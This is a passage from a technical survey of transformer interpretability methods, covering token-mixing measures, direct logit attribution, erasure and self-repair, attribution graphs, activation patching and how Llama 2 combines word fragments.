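The method keeps the attention scores fixed because deleting the token from the layer's input would change the queries and keys. Every other token would then receive a different weight, and the comparison would no longer isolate one token's content. This choice is reasonable, but the measure therefore leaves out a token's influence on what the heads attend to. The cosine also ignores changes in the vector's length.

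Value Zeroing doesn't strictly measure what share of a hidden state comes from each token. If two tokens supply the same information, removing either may change little, so both get low scores even though the hidden state contains that information. If the MLP detects a pair of tokens, removing either can eliminate the whole effect, which gives each a high score. Mohebbi and colleagues normalize the scores to add up to one, which makes them comparable between tokens but doesn't turn them into shares. The method also leaves the residual connection intact, so it can't measure how much of a hidden state comes from its own token.

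### Carrying whole vectors through the layers

GlobEnc, ALTI and the whole-network version of Value Zeroing all reduce each contribution to a single number before combining layers, which loses information about direction. In the three-token example, position 2 contains 30 per cent token 1 and 70 per cent token 2 after layer 1. Suppose the head in layer 2 can read only a direction that contains token 1's part and none of token 2's. Everything position 3 receives from position 2 then comes from token 1, but rollout still splits this share of 0.30 into 0.09 for token 1 and 0.21 for token 2.

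Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, kept the vectors separate instead. Their method writes each hidden state as a sum with one vector for every input token:

h(i) = h(i←1) + h(i←2) + … + h(i←N)

It then passes each of these vectors through the next layer. The part of the attention output that belongs to input token k is

Attn(i←k) = Σ a(i,j)·W h(j←k)

where the sum runs over all heads and all positions j. Position j may hold parts of many tokens, and this formula follows each part separately. In the example, the head would pass on token 1's part of position 2 and block token 2's part, so the credit would go to the right token.

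In the MLP, DecompX replaces each neuron's activation function g with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the neuron's actual input and output. A token that contributes x to the neuron's total input s is then credited with x·g(s)/s of the output. Kobayashi and colleagues later derived the same formula from integrated gradients. Biases don't come from any token, so DecompX divides each bias among the tokens according to how strongly their vectors align with it, in either the same or the opposite direction.

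The parts always add up to the actual hidden state, but this doesn't prove that the credits are right, because many ways of splitting a hidden state have the same property. DecompX holds the attention scores, normalization divisors and slopes fixed at their values from the normal run, so it doesn't credit tokens for influencing them. In the sentence about Mary and John, the second "John" helps the model predict "Mary", but DecompX would give it no credit for steering attention to "Mary".

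Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, or LIG, the method of Suzuki and colleagues described above, does give credit for steering, within one layer. Let F(i) be the module's output at position i, with F₀(i) the output at the baseline and Fₐ(i) the output when all inputs have covered a fraction a of the distance from the baseline to their actual values. The credit for input x(j), with baseline x₀(j), is

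LIG(i,j) = (x(j) − x₀(j)) · ∫₀¹ ∇ⱼ‖Fₐ(i) − F₀(i)‖ da / ‖F(i) − F₀(i)‖

Here ∇ⱼ is the sensitivity to x(j), and the integral averages it over the path. The credits sum to one. To get a result for a layer, the method multiplies each token's credit in a head by that head's credit in the MLP and sums the products over heads.

The formula keeps only the length of the change in the output, so LIG, unlike DecompX, doesn't record the direction of each token's contribution. Suzuki and colleagues ran the consistency check described above on 1,700 sentences of newspaper text, but the check didn't compare the credits with the model's behavior when its input changes.

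Suzuki and colleagues also plotted how much tokens in one sentence contributed to each other at each layer. In the first layer, each token drew mainly on its neighbours. Around the fifth layer, the phrase "The firm's drop in net" drew increasingly on "a decline of 19%" later in the sentence, and in the last three layers the contributions spread more evenly. They describe this as a qualitative reading, and one sentence can't show that the same sequence occurs in general.

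### How researchers test these measures

A measure is faithful if it reflects what the model does. Since nobody can look up a hidden state's true composition, all tests of faithfulness are indirect.

The GlobEnc results measure agreement with gradients. This test takes little compute, but it assumes that gradients are faithful, and different gradient methods often disagree. A gradient also describes the effect of a very small change, which can differ from the effect of removing a token.

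Deletion tests remove tokens and watch the output. Ferrando and colleagues used two standard versions:

comprehensiveness = average of [p(all tokens) − p(all but the top k%)]

sufficiency = average of [p(all tokens) − p(only the top k%)]

Here p is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, and k takes the values 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50. If a measure correctly identifies the important tokens, removing them should lower p a lot, and keeping only those tokens should lower it only slightly. Ferrando and colleagues found that ALTI beat the gradient methods they tried in every combination of three encoders and four datasets, though only slightly on short sentences.

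Whether ALTI does better than integrated gradients depends on the task. The DecompX paper used a related test that replaces the tokens each method ranks as most important with the mask token, then averages accuracy over different proportions of masked tokens. Lower accuracy is better. On SST-2, accuracy was 57.7 per cent with ALTI, 64.5 per cent with integrated gradients and 40.8 per cent with DecompX. On MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients did better than ALTI (40.8 against 45.9 per cent), and DecompX was again best, at 32.6 per cent.

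A third approach uses sentences in which grammar determines the relevant word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the model has to choose "do" because of "pictures". Mohebbi and colleagues hid the verb or another agreeing word in 2,138 such sentences and checked how much credit each measure gave to the word that determined its form. BERT chose the right form 96 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, so it presumably used these determining words. Raw attention gave them less credit than random scores did, and Value Zeroing gave them more than the other measures of mixing did.

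This test also assumes that the model gets its answer from the decisive word, though it might partly use other cues. To check this, Mohebbi and colleagues trained probes to read singular or plural from the mask token's hidden state at each layer. The probes tended to do better at layers where Value Zeroing scored the decisive word higher, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But BERT-base has only twelve layers, so the correlation is based on very few points.

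For gradient × input the same correlation was −0.96, and Mohebbi and colleagues took this as a sign that gradient scores are unreliable for single layers. But the scores may be valid for what they measured, which was how much the output depended on the hidden state at "pictures" in a given layer. Once attention has copied the information to the mask token, the output no longer depends on the copy at "pictures", so the score should fall just as the probe improves.

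Two measures can agree closely and still both be inaccurate. On SST-2, GlobEnc agreed closely with gradient × input (0.77), but in the masking test in *DecompX*, both were much worse than DecompX at finding the tokens that the prediction depended on. Accuracy fell only to 67.1 per cent with GlobEnc's ranking and 66.7 per cent with that of gradient × input. On the grammatical sentences, GlobEnc's correlation with blank-out was −0.01 in the pre-trained model. Value Zeroing, the best of the measures there, reached only 0.26, and 0.31 after fine-tuning.

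Deleting tokens produces text unlike the training data, which may itself change the output. Modarressi and colleagues therefore used the mask token, which BERT was trained with. Blank-out replaces one token at a time, so it gives low scores to tokens that duplicate each other. Removing a token also changes attention scores and MLP activations throughout the network, whereas DecompX holds them fixed, so an accurate account of the original hidden state may not predict the effect of deletion.

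Most importantly, deleting tokens tests which ones matter for the output. A hidden state can contain a lot of information about a token that the prediction never uses, and a measure that correctly counts that information will do badly on this test. Unlike the other vector-based measures, DecompX continues through the classifier at the end of the model and can give a token positive credit for one class and negative credit for another. When Modarressi and colleagues removed this step, DecompX's score fell by more than when they removed the MLP. Part of its lead therefore comes from attributing the output, which is a separate problem from measuring what a hidden state contains. DecompX still beat GlobEnc when both used only the hidden state, even without the MLP and the biases, which supports carrying vectors instead of single numbers.

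### Decoder models since 2025

No one seems to have repeated these comparisons on current decoders. Modarressi and colleagues didn't have the resources to evaluate DecompX on GPT-2, and Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing only on encoders. LIG, the newest of the measures, has results only for BERT-base. Kobayashi and colleagues came closest in 2024, when they applied the length-based analysis to small versions of GPT-2 and OPT, but they didn't test faithfulness by deleting tokens.

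*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) contains the closest recent test of token attribution on decoders. It tests its own method and three others with an input-flipping check, but all four attribute a prediction to the input tokens rather than dividing up a hidden state. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) computes contributions inside autoregressive models from the closeness of vectors, much as ALTI does. It uses them to trace how knowledge stored in the MLPs shapes the next token, but this doesn't establish that the contributions are faithful.

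The formulas also need adjusting, because current decoders don't normalize the stream itself between blocks and so have no direct counterpart to GlobEnc's pair of normalizations. Deletion tests are harder too, because GPT-style models aren't trained with a mask token, and any replacement for a deleted token may itself affect the prediction.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits each hidden state in GPT-2 Medium into the embedding of the position's own token and a contextual part, which it does not divide among individual tokens. The embedding has a length of about 3.1 throughout the network, while the contextual part grows from 6.3 near the start to 9.7 near the end. By length, the token's share would fall from 33 to 24 per cent. But the contextual part appears to include everything the network adds after the embedding, so some of it may be information that MLPs computed from the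 token itself.

The two parts also point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. At the later lengths, their sum would be about 9.1 long, which is shorter than the contextual part alone. A measure based on length would attribute a quarter of the vector to the token, even though the token's part makes the vector shorter. Ferrando and colleagues raised this problem for BERT. The paper suggests that context overwrites the token's identity. However, the cosine could also be negative because the layers cancel a direction that all embeddings share, which wouldn't remove anything specific to the token.

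*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses variance instead of length. Its "token share" is the fraction of the variance in what an attention channel reads that comes from the token at that position rather than from its context. In the first layer the share must be exactly 1, because each position still holds only its own token, and the measurement passes this check. In the later layers of a 12-layer baseline model, the share is between 0.61 and 0.98. The feed-forward unit in each layer reads the stream after attention has written to it, so the difference between its token share and the attention channel's shows how much context that layer's attention adds. In the baseline model this difference peaks at 0.54 in the second layer. Because variance is calculated over a set of inputs, token share can't show how much each token contributes to one particular hidden state.

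## Measuring what tokens and layers contribute to the output

A hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the prediction. In the Colosseum prompt, a probe at "of" might recover the word "The", even though that information doesn't make "Rome" any more likely relative to "Paris". In the sentence about Mary and John, the second "John" affects the prediction mainly by steering attention.

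Most methods for measuring effects on the output build on direct logit attribution, which splits the logit of a candidate next token into contributions from each component that wrote to the residual stream at the last position.

### Direct logit attribution

The final hidden state h is the sum of the embedding and all attention and MLP outputs at its position. The model normalizes h and takes the dot product with u(t), the unembedding vector of candidate t:

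logit(t) = u(t) · γ(h − mean of h)/s

As before, γ is a learned scale and s is the divisor. If we hold s fixed at its value for the given input, everything else is linear, and each component's output c makes its own contribution:

logit(t) = Σ u(t) · γ(c − mean of c)/s

The sum includes the embedding and every attention and MLP output. If the final normalization has a learned shift, the shift adds a constant. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the running sum after a given layer, whereas direct attribution applies it to each term separately.

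Suppose a model has only three components, with two-dimensional outputs. After scaling, the unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "Rome" and (1, −1) for "Paris":

| Component | Normalized output | Logit for "Rome" | Logit for "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention head | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| MLP | (−1, 3) | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| Sum | (2, 4) | 6 | −2 | 8 |

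The embedding adds 1 to both logits, which doesn't affect the choice between the two cities. Researchers therefore usually attribute the difference between two logits, or first subtract the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from u(t). In this example, the MLP contributes most to the difference, mainly by lowering the logit for "Paris".

Since a head's output is a weighted sum over positions, the same formula also gives the direct contribution of each hidden state the head reads. This is not the same as the contribution of the token at that position, because the hidden state there may already contain information from other tokens.

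In real models, the contributions largely cancel out. *Through the Looking Glass* counts single MLP neurons and single dimensions of attention heads as components. In its 12-layer baseline model, the 53 components with the largest contributions add up to 90 per cent of the net total for a typical prediction. Reaching 90 per cent of the sum of absolute values takes 23,971 components. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net total, and in the baseline they were twenty times as large.

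The paper argues that the small count is correct and that the opposing contributions are a by-product of keeping the residual stream organized. But the count is small partly because the paper measures contributions against the net. If the negative contributions are twenty times the net, the positive ones must be twenty-one times the net, so the 53 components supply only about 4 per cent of the total upward push on the prediction. Removing components gives better evidence for the small count. Removing the 128 with the largest contributions changed nearly every prediction, while removing the same number at random changed at most 5 per cent of them.

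Holding s fixed also causes problems when researchers compare attributions with the effects of removing components. Removing components usually shortens the residual stream, so s falls and the logits grow in size. In GPT-2, this made the predicted token's logit change in the opposite direction from the attribution. "Through the Looking Glass" therefore measures the gap between that token's logit and its strongest competitor's. A shift common to all logits doesn't affect this gap, although a smaller s still widens it.

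### Direct and indirect effects

Direct attribution leaves out everything that later components compute from c. Removing c changes their outputs too, so the total effect, again with s fixed, is

total effect of c = direct contribution of c + Σ direct contribution of [k with c present − k with c removed]

where the sum runs over all later components k. This second part is the indirect effect.

Wang and colleagues (2023) found a now well-studied circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that handles sentences like the Mary and John example. As *Every Component Is a Lookup* summarizes it, "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. Other heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and S-inhibition heads use this to stop the name movers from attending to "John". Direct attribution is good at finding the name movers but can miss the rest of the circuit, because those heads work mainly by changing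 what the name movers do. Components at earlier positions have no direct contribution, since only the residual stream at the last position goes into the prediction.

"Through the Looking Glass" shows that direct contributions alone can miss components needed to produce the output. It describes a search for the smallest set of components that could still produce the original token when every other component at the last position was set to zero. The typical set had eight of the 46,080 components. The eight components with the largest direct contributions reproduced the token in only 7 per cent of cases. A component with a large direct contribution needs input from others, which may contribute nothing directly themselves. The search required the answer in advance, and the rest of the sequence ran as normal, so eight components are enough only for the computation at the last position.

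### When one component writes and another removes

Direct attribution can also assign a component a large contribution that never reaches the output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer GPT-2-style model, where later heads consistently erase the output of a head in the first layer.

To track the head's output b through the network, they measured how much of it was present in another vector a:

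projection ratio = (a · b)/‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means that vector a contains all of vector b, 0 means that a contains nothing in b's direction, and −1 means that a would cancel b exactly. Over 300 samples of training text, the ratio between the residual stream and the head's output stayed at about 1 from when the head wrote its output through the second layer. It fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7 per cent of the earlier head's output.

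The later heads could have been writing in that direction for some unrelated reason. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the vectors that supplied the later heads' values and changed nothing else. The ratio after the third layer's attention then stayed at 0.91. The later heads therefore read what the first head wrote and write back its negative, as Elhage and colleagues had suspected from weights alone.

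Janiak and colleagues compared the direct contributions of the writer and the erasers to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. They counted only the part of the erasers' output that depended on the writer. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasers cancelled about 61 per cent of the writer's apparent contribution on average. Direct attribution lists both as important components with opposite roles, although much of their effect on the output cancels out.

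To show how this could mislead a researcher, they wrote four prompts whose correct answers lie in the writer's output direction. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The writer gets a significant share of the credit under direct attribution. But when they replaced the writer's input with unrelated text, its attributed share hardly changed, whereas the same replacement greatly changed the contributions of other highly ranked heads.

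This last test shows a slightly different problem from erasure. A head that writes much the same thing for every prompt can't explain why the model prefers "bottom" here, even if nothing erases its output. Testing prompts with different correct answers would reveal such a head, because its constant contribution would help some answers and hurt others. Janiak and colleagues recommend doing this, along with activation patching.

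This finding comes from one head of one small model. "Through the Looking Glass" reports cancellation in models with up to 7 billion parameters, but that doesn't show that erasure is common in them, because components can have opposite effects on a logit without one reading and removing the other's output.

### Self-repair

Removing a component can have less effect than its direct contribution suggests because other components compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair. In the baseline model of "Through the Looking Glass", removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42 to 50 per cent of the sum of those contributions. The paper attributes the shortfall to self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda had reported earlier.

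Erasure would produce the same shortfall, however. Suppose a component contributes 2 to the logit and an eraser contributes −1.2. If we remove the component, the eraser's contribution also drops to zero, so the logit falls by 0.8. The logit would fall by the same amount if there were no eraser, but a backup component that normally contributes nothing contributed 1.2 once the first was removed.

Erasure and self-repair differ in the normal run, before anything is removed. With erasure, the two components together add only 0.8 to the logit, so direct attribution overstates what the first one achieves. With self-repair, the first component supplies the full 2, and the removal test understates its role. A researcher can tell the two apart by checking whether the later component already writes in the opposite direction in the normal run, which only an eraser does. The 42 to 50 per cent figure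 doesn't distinguish between them.

### Tracing contributions back to input tokens

To get from hidden states to tokens, one can combine direct attribution with a measure of mixing. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, did this with ALTI, the closeness-based measure described above. Their method, ALTI-Logit, takes the direct contribution D(l,j) of the hidden state at position j through layer l's attention, and multiplies it by M(l−1,j,k), the share of that hidden state that ALTI assigns to input token k:

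credit of token k = Σ D(l,j) · M(l−1,j,k)

The sum runs over all layers and positions. In the paper's example, two hidden states contribute 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it gets a credit of 10·½ + 4·¼ = 6.

After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have". ALTI-Logit attributes the difference mainly to "report", the word that determines the verb's form. Gradient and deletion methods didn't identify it. On larger sets of such sentences, and in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, ALTI-Logit also ranked the decisive word higher than those methods did. A simpler version, which treats each hidden state as if it contained only its own token, did about as well. ALTI-Logit was better mainly when the decisive word was far from the prediction, where one would expect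 more mixing between tokens.

ALTI-Logit has two weaknesses. It divides only attention's contributions among the tokens, so what the MLPs write at the last position isn't credited to any token. Like rollout, it also assigns credit by each token's share of the whole vector, regardless of which token the relevant part came from.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used the same closeness measure to extract a graph of the computation behind a prediction. The nodes are hidden states, and the edges are the vectors that flow into them from attention heads, MLPs and the residual connection. The procedure works from the top down:

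1. Start from the final hidden state at the last position.
2. Compute the importance of every vector that was added to form it, using the ALTI formula for closeness to the sum.
3. Keep the edges above a threshold (0.01 to 0.04 in the paper's examples) and move to the hidden states they come from.
4. Repeat until no edges are left to follow.

This method takes one run of the model. It took 5 seconds for 50 examples of the Mary and John task, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. In GPT-2 small, the graphs included most of the heads in the known circuit, along with several general-purpose heads that patching had left out. Patching left them out because they were equally active in the comparison sentences, which had three different names.

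Because the method needs no second prompt, Ferrando and Voita could apply it to ordinary text. They ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 web sentences and looked for attention heads with a consistent role. Several heads took most of their input from the previous token, and almost all of these were by far the most important heads in their layers. In the lower layers, they also found "subword merging heads", which bring information from a word's earlier fragments to its later ones without simply reading the previous token. These heads were among the most important in their layers when the current token was a later fragment, and unimportant otherwise. This is direct evidence that Llama 2 brings information from a word's fragments together in its lower layers, though it doesn't show that the model composes them into a word.

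The importance scores measure how much an edge contributes to a hidden state, and the procedure never uses the logit of the predicted token. The routes therefore describe how the final vector was built, including parts that don't affect the prediction. The scores also have no sign, so, as "Every Component Is a Lookup" points out, a head that suppresses "John" looks the same as one that promotes it.

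### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides this score among the layer's inputs so that the total stays the same, a principle that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls conservation. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts the method to transformers.

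In practice the method is a modified gradient calculation. As *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains, the relevance of an input x is

R(x) = x · (modified gradient of the logit with respect to x)

The modifications apply to activation functions, attention and normalization. An activation function, for example, passes on its relevance unchanged, which amounts to the rule DecompX uses. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of tokens.

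A product x·y needs another rule, because multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient credits both inputs with x·y, which adds up to twice the output. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that halves the gradient at such products. It also stops the gradient at queries and keys, so tokens get no credit for their effect on the attention weights.

Arora and colleagues used it to trace what activates individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer and found the texts that activated each one most strongly. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers, and deeper neurons drew on more distant context. They also identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to a prediction. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier position than the one making the prediction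 more than half of the time, and direct attribution would have missed it there.

As with DecompX, the credits assigned to tokens can add up to the output and still differ from the effect of removing each token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this difference.

### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

The methods described so far attribute a prediction to tokens, heads or neurons. A graph of neurons is hard to interpret because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replaced the MLPs with a separately trained network of "features", units that are rarely active and often have a recognizable meaning. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The team trained such networks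 for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features.

The largest replacement for the 18-layer model produced the same top token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining error at each layer as a separate node, so that the output matches exactly. They also fix the attention scores and normalization divisors at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum over earlier nodes, and an edge in the attribution graph is one term in this sum:

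edge from m to n = (activation of m) × (fixed weight from m to n)

After pruning, a graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and about 80 per cent of the explained behaviour.

When the 18-layer model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it continues with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and each runs through features that promote the word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing what the model attends to, which a graph with fixed attention scores can't show.

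This gap matters most when choosing where to attend is the difficult part of the task. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which indicates that the model copied the name. But the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that name rather than another word. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph links the letter "B" in the question to the answer "B" without showing why the model attended to that letter.

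### Explaining where the model attends

Queries and keys are linear functions of the (normalized) residual stream. If we write the stream at each position as a sum of features, we can therefore multiply out the dot product behind each attention score:

score(i,j) = Σ [feature m at position i, as a query] · [feature n at position j, as a key]

The sum has a term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) combines this with a record of how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

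In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" from these heads' attention scores made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict other common aunt names. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended to features that mark an answer as correct.

Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to get this effect. When they kept the other heads' attention scores fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that when those scores can change, later heads make up for the ones that stop attending, which would be self-repair in where heads attend.

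The decomposition explains scores before the softmax, but a head's final weights depend on the scores of all positions. A position can get a high weight because another position's score was low, and finding such cases still requires looking through the results by hand. To make the method work, Kamath and colleagues used features of the residual stream at every layer. As a result, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for one prompt.

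A single head may also be the wrong unit to measure. In earlier experiments, which they call preliminary, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (*Progress on Attention*) trained features that could move information through any combination of a layer's heads. When each feature was restricted to one head, two to four times as many had to be active for the same accuracy. Joint features for two layers were also more efficient than separate features for each layer. If models spread one function over several heads and layers, any one head's contribution is only part of that function.

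Other groups have worked on the same gap. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space of queries and keys into interpretable parts.

### A recursion through queries, keys and values

"Every Component Is a Lookup", from May 2026, decomposes attention scores without training any extra features. It treats attention and the MLP as the same operation, a weighted sum of vectors. In attention, the weights come from the softmax and the vectors from other positions. In an MLP, the weights are the neurons' activations and the vectors are their fixed output weights.

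The method starts from each component's direct contribution to the logit. It splits a head's contribution among the positions the head read from, and then splits each position's part among the earlier components that wrote there. A component can get credit for influencing the key, the query or the value. For an MLP, the method first splits the contribution among neurons. The process repeats until all the credit has reached the input embeddings.

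In tests on 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John, versions that followed only keys ranked the correct name first among all tokens at most 21 per cent of the time in GPT-2 small. Of the three versions that also followed queries and values, the best did so 97 per cent of the time. The other two reached 51 and 64 per cent because the start-of-text token, an attention sink, received much of the credit.

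Crediting "Mary" for predicting "Mary" could reflect only copying, so a more demanding test attributed the logit for "John". The first "John" received 22 per cent of the positive credit and the second only 7 per cent, about as much as an unrelated name in the same place. In control sentences with three different names, the last name received 24 per cent for predicting itself. The method therefore detects that the second "John" triggers the suppression of its own name. Across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the first "John" always received more credit than the second, though the gap was much smaller at 2.8 billion than at the neighbouring sizes.

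The method also recovered three known connections in the GPT-2 circuit, such as the one from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries. In each case, the expected type of head appeared in over 95 per cent of traces. But this worked best when the researchers already knew whether to look at queries, keys or values. Without that filter, MLPs and early heads accumulate large scores simply because many paths run through them. Other choices are also arbitrary, including the weight of one third given to each of the three routes. All these tests use one task with a known answer, and the researchers used that same task to select the best version of the method.

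### What activation patching adds

All of these methods describe a single run of the model. Patching changes the run, so it measures a component's total effect, including how later components respond. It would have exposed the writing head in GELU-4L, since replacing that head's input left its attributed contributions in place even when the context no longer supported them. Researchers can also patch only the route between two components, as Janiak and colleagues did when they stopped the writing head's output from reaching the heads that erase it.

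Patching results depend on the input chosen for comparison. In one standard task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number greater than 32. An earlier patching study used a starting year ending in 01 as its neutral comparison. Ferrando and Voita argue that this isn't neutral, because the model still has to rule out 00. In their importance scores, the heads that compare the years were almost as active with 01 as in the original task, and became less important only when the year ended in 00. They conclude that patching is fragile. A fairer conclusion might be that each comparison tests something different, and the researcher has to know what. Ferrando and Voita also showed the difference with their own scores and didn't repeat the patches.

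Replacing a component's output requires a replacement value, usually zero, an average, or the component's output on another text. In "Through the Looking Glass", the choice made little difference when the removed components had large contributions, and the three options' effects on the same predictions differed by at most seven percentage points. The choice matters more when a test removes nearly everything and keeps only a small set of components.

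Direct attribution and patching are therefore most useful together. A large direct contribution with a small total effect suggests erasure or self-repair. A component that has a large total effect despite a small direct contribution affects the output mainly through other components.

| Method | What it attributes to what | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | A logit to components at the last position | One forward pass | Misses indirect effects; credits both writer and eraser (Janiak and colleagues) |
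| ALTI-Logit (Ferrando and colleagues) | A logit to input tokens, through attention | One forward pass plus mixing tables | Leaves MLP contributions unassigned; splits effects by share of the vector |
| Information flow routes (Ferrando and Voita) | The final hidden state to earlier hidden states, heads and MLPs | One forward pass; 5 seconds for 50 examples | No signs; ignores queries and keys; not specific to one logit |
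| AttnLRP | A logit to input tokens or internal units | One forward and one backward pass | Can disagree with the effect of removing a token |
| Attribution graphs (Ameisen and colleagues) | A logit to features, tokens and error nodes | Training a replacement network for each model | Fixed attention scores hide why the model attends where it does |
| Attribution graphs with attention scores (Kamath and colleagues) | Also attention scores to pairs of features | Training features for every layer | Doesn't fully explain competition between positions |
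| Key-value recursion (*Every Component Is a Lookup*) | A logit to paths and input tokens | One forward pass, then calculations that grow with the square of the number of layers | Favours components on many paths; tested on one task |
| Activation patching | A change in output to a replaced vector | About one forward pass per replacement | Depends on the comparison prompt; self-repair hides effects |

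## How word fragments are combined into a word

Researchers have traced detokenization in more detail than any other kind of merging, partly because they can compare a split word with its single-token version. Most other combinations of tokens have no such version. For example, Llama 2 normally processes "table" as one token, but a researcher can feed it "ta" and "ble" and check whether the hidden state at "ble" comes to resemble the one for the intact word.

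Ferrando and Voita found subword merging heads in Llama 2, which show that the model brings a word's fragments together in its lower layers. These heads don't show that the model forms a vector for the word, but later experiments suggest that it does. Most of those experiments indicate that attention collects information from the fragments at the last fragment, and that MLPs turn it into a vector for the word. The results conflict on whether the MLPs look the word up or compute its vector.

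### Reading whole words from the last fragment

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether Llama 2-7B represents words and nonwords differently. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping each in a position where it normally occurs (so "ing" stayed at the end). A probe classified the hidden state at the last token by comparing it with the four most similar examples in its training set. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 per cent at layer 13. (The hidden-state layers for this paper follow its own numbering and may be off by one.)

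The probe might have detected familiar token sequences rather than complete words, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test with the next-to-last token of longer words, where accuracy was only 61 per cent. They conclude that the signal depends on the whole word being present, but a detector of familiar sequences would also do worse with one token fewer. The probe's errors suggest that familiarity matters, since it classified the rare word "Unitarianism" as a nonword and "nonwith" as a word.

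A harder test is to identify the word from the hidden state at its last fragment. Kaplan and colleagues randomly split single-token words from Wikipedia text into two to five fragments, then found the vocabulary entry closest to that hidden state. This is the logit lens with the input embeddings in place of the unembedding matrix, because the unembedding matrix would favour the next word over the current one. At layer 15, the closest entry was the original word more than 80 per cent of the time, and 93.2 per cent of the words were recovered in at least one layer. When typos had caused the split, the closest entry was the correctly spelled word about 40 per cent of the time at the best layer.

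This method can't work for words that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no vocabulary entry. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt so that the model's output describes it. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with the hidden state of the last fragment in place of the word. The model wrote the correct word in 64 per cent of cases when the hidden state came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer's hidden state produced the correct word.

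Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may not have the missing words in its internal vocabulary, but the words could also be present in a form that the prompt doesn't bring out. Successes are ambiguous too, because the inserted vector passes through all the layers again, and this second run may finish combining the fragments. The 64 per cent therefore shows how often one vector contains enough to identify the word, but it doesn't show that the word was complete by layer 7.

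These vectors contain information that an average of the fragments' embeddings lacks. Kaplan and colleagues mapped them linearly into the embedding space and added them to the vocabulary as new entries, then trained a small correction while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token in Wikipedia text was 51.9 per cent, almost the same as before (52.2). It was 47.3 per cent when the new entries were averages of the fragments' embeddings.

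The proposed explanation has two steps. First, attention seems to collect the fragments early, since the last token of a two-token word attends to the token before it more than an ordinary single-token word does in layers 2 and 3, and less in most later layers. The MLPs then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon" in their weights and add it to the residual stream.

To test the MLPs' role, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for MLP outputs that matched the full word. When they set these outputs to zero, which affected about 5 per cent of the layers, recovery of the word fell from 85 to 18 per cent. Zeroing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. The test is partly circular, because they chose the outputs for their similarity to the word vector they also used to measure recovery.

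Another of their tests avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. When country names were split in two, the model gave the right capital 88 per cent of the time. Zeroing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74 per cent, and zeroing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41 per cent.

### Separating attention from the MLP

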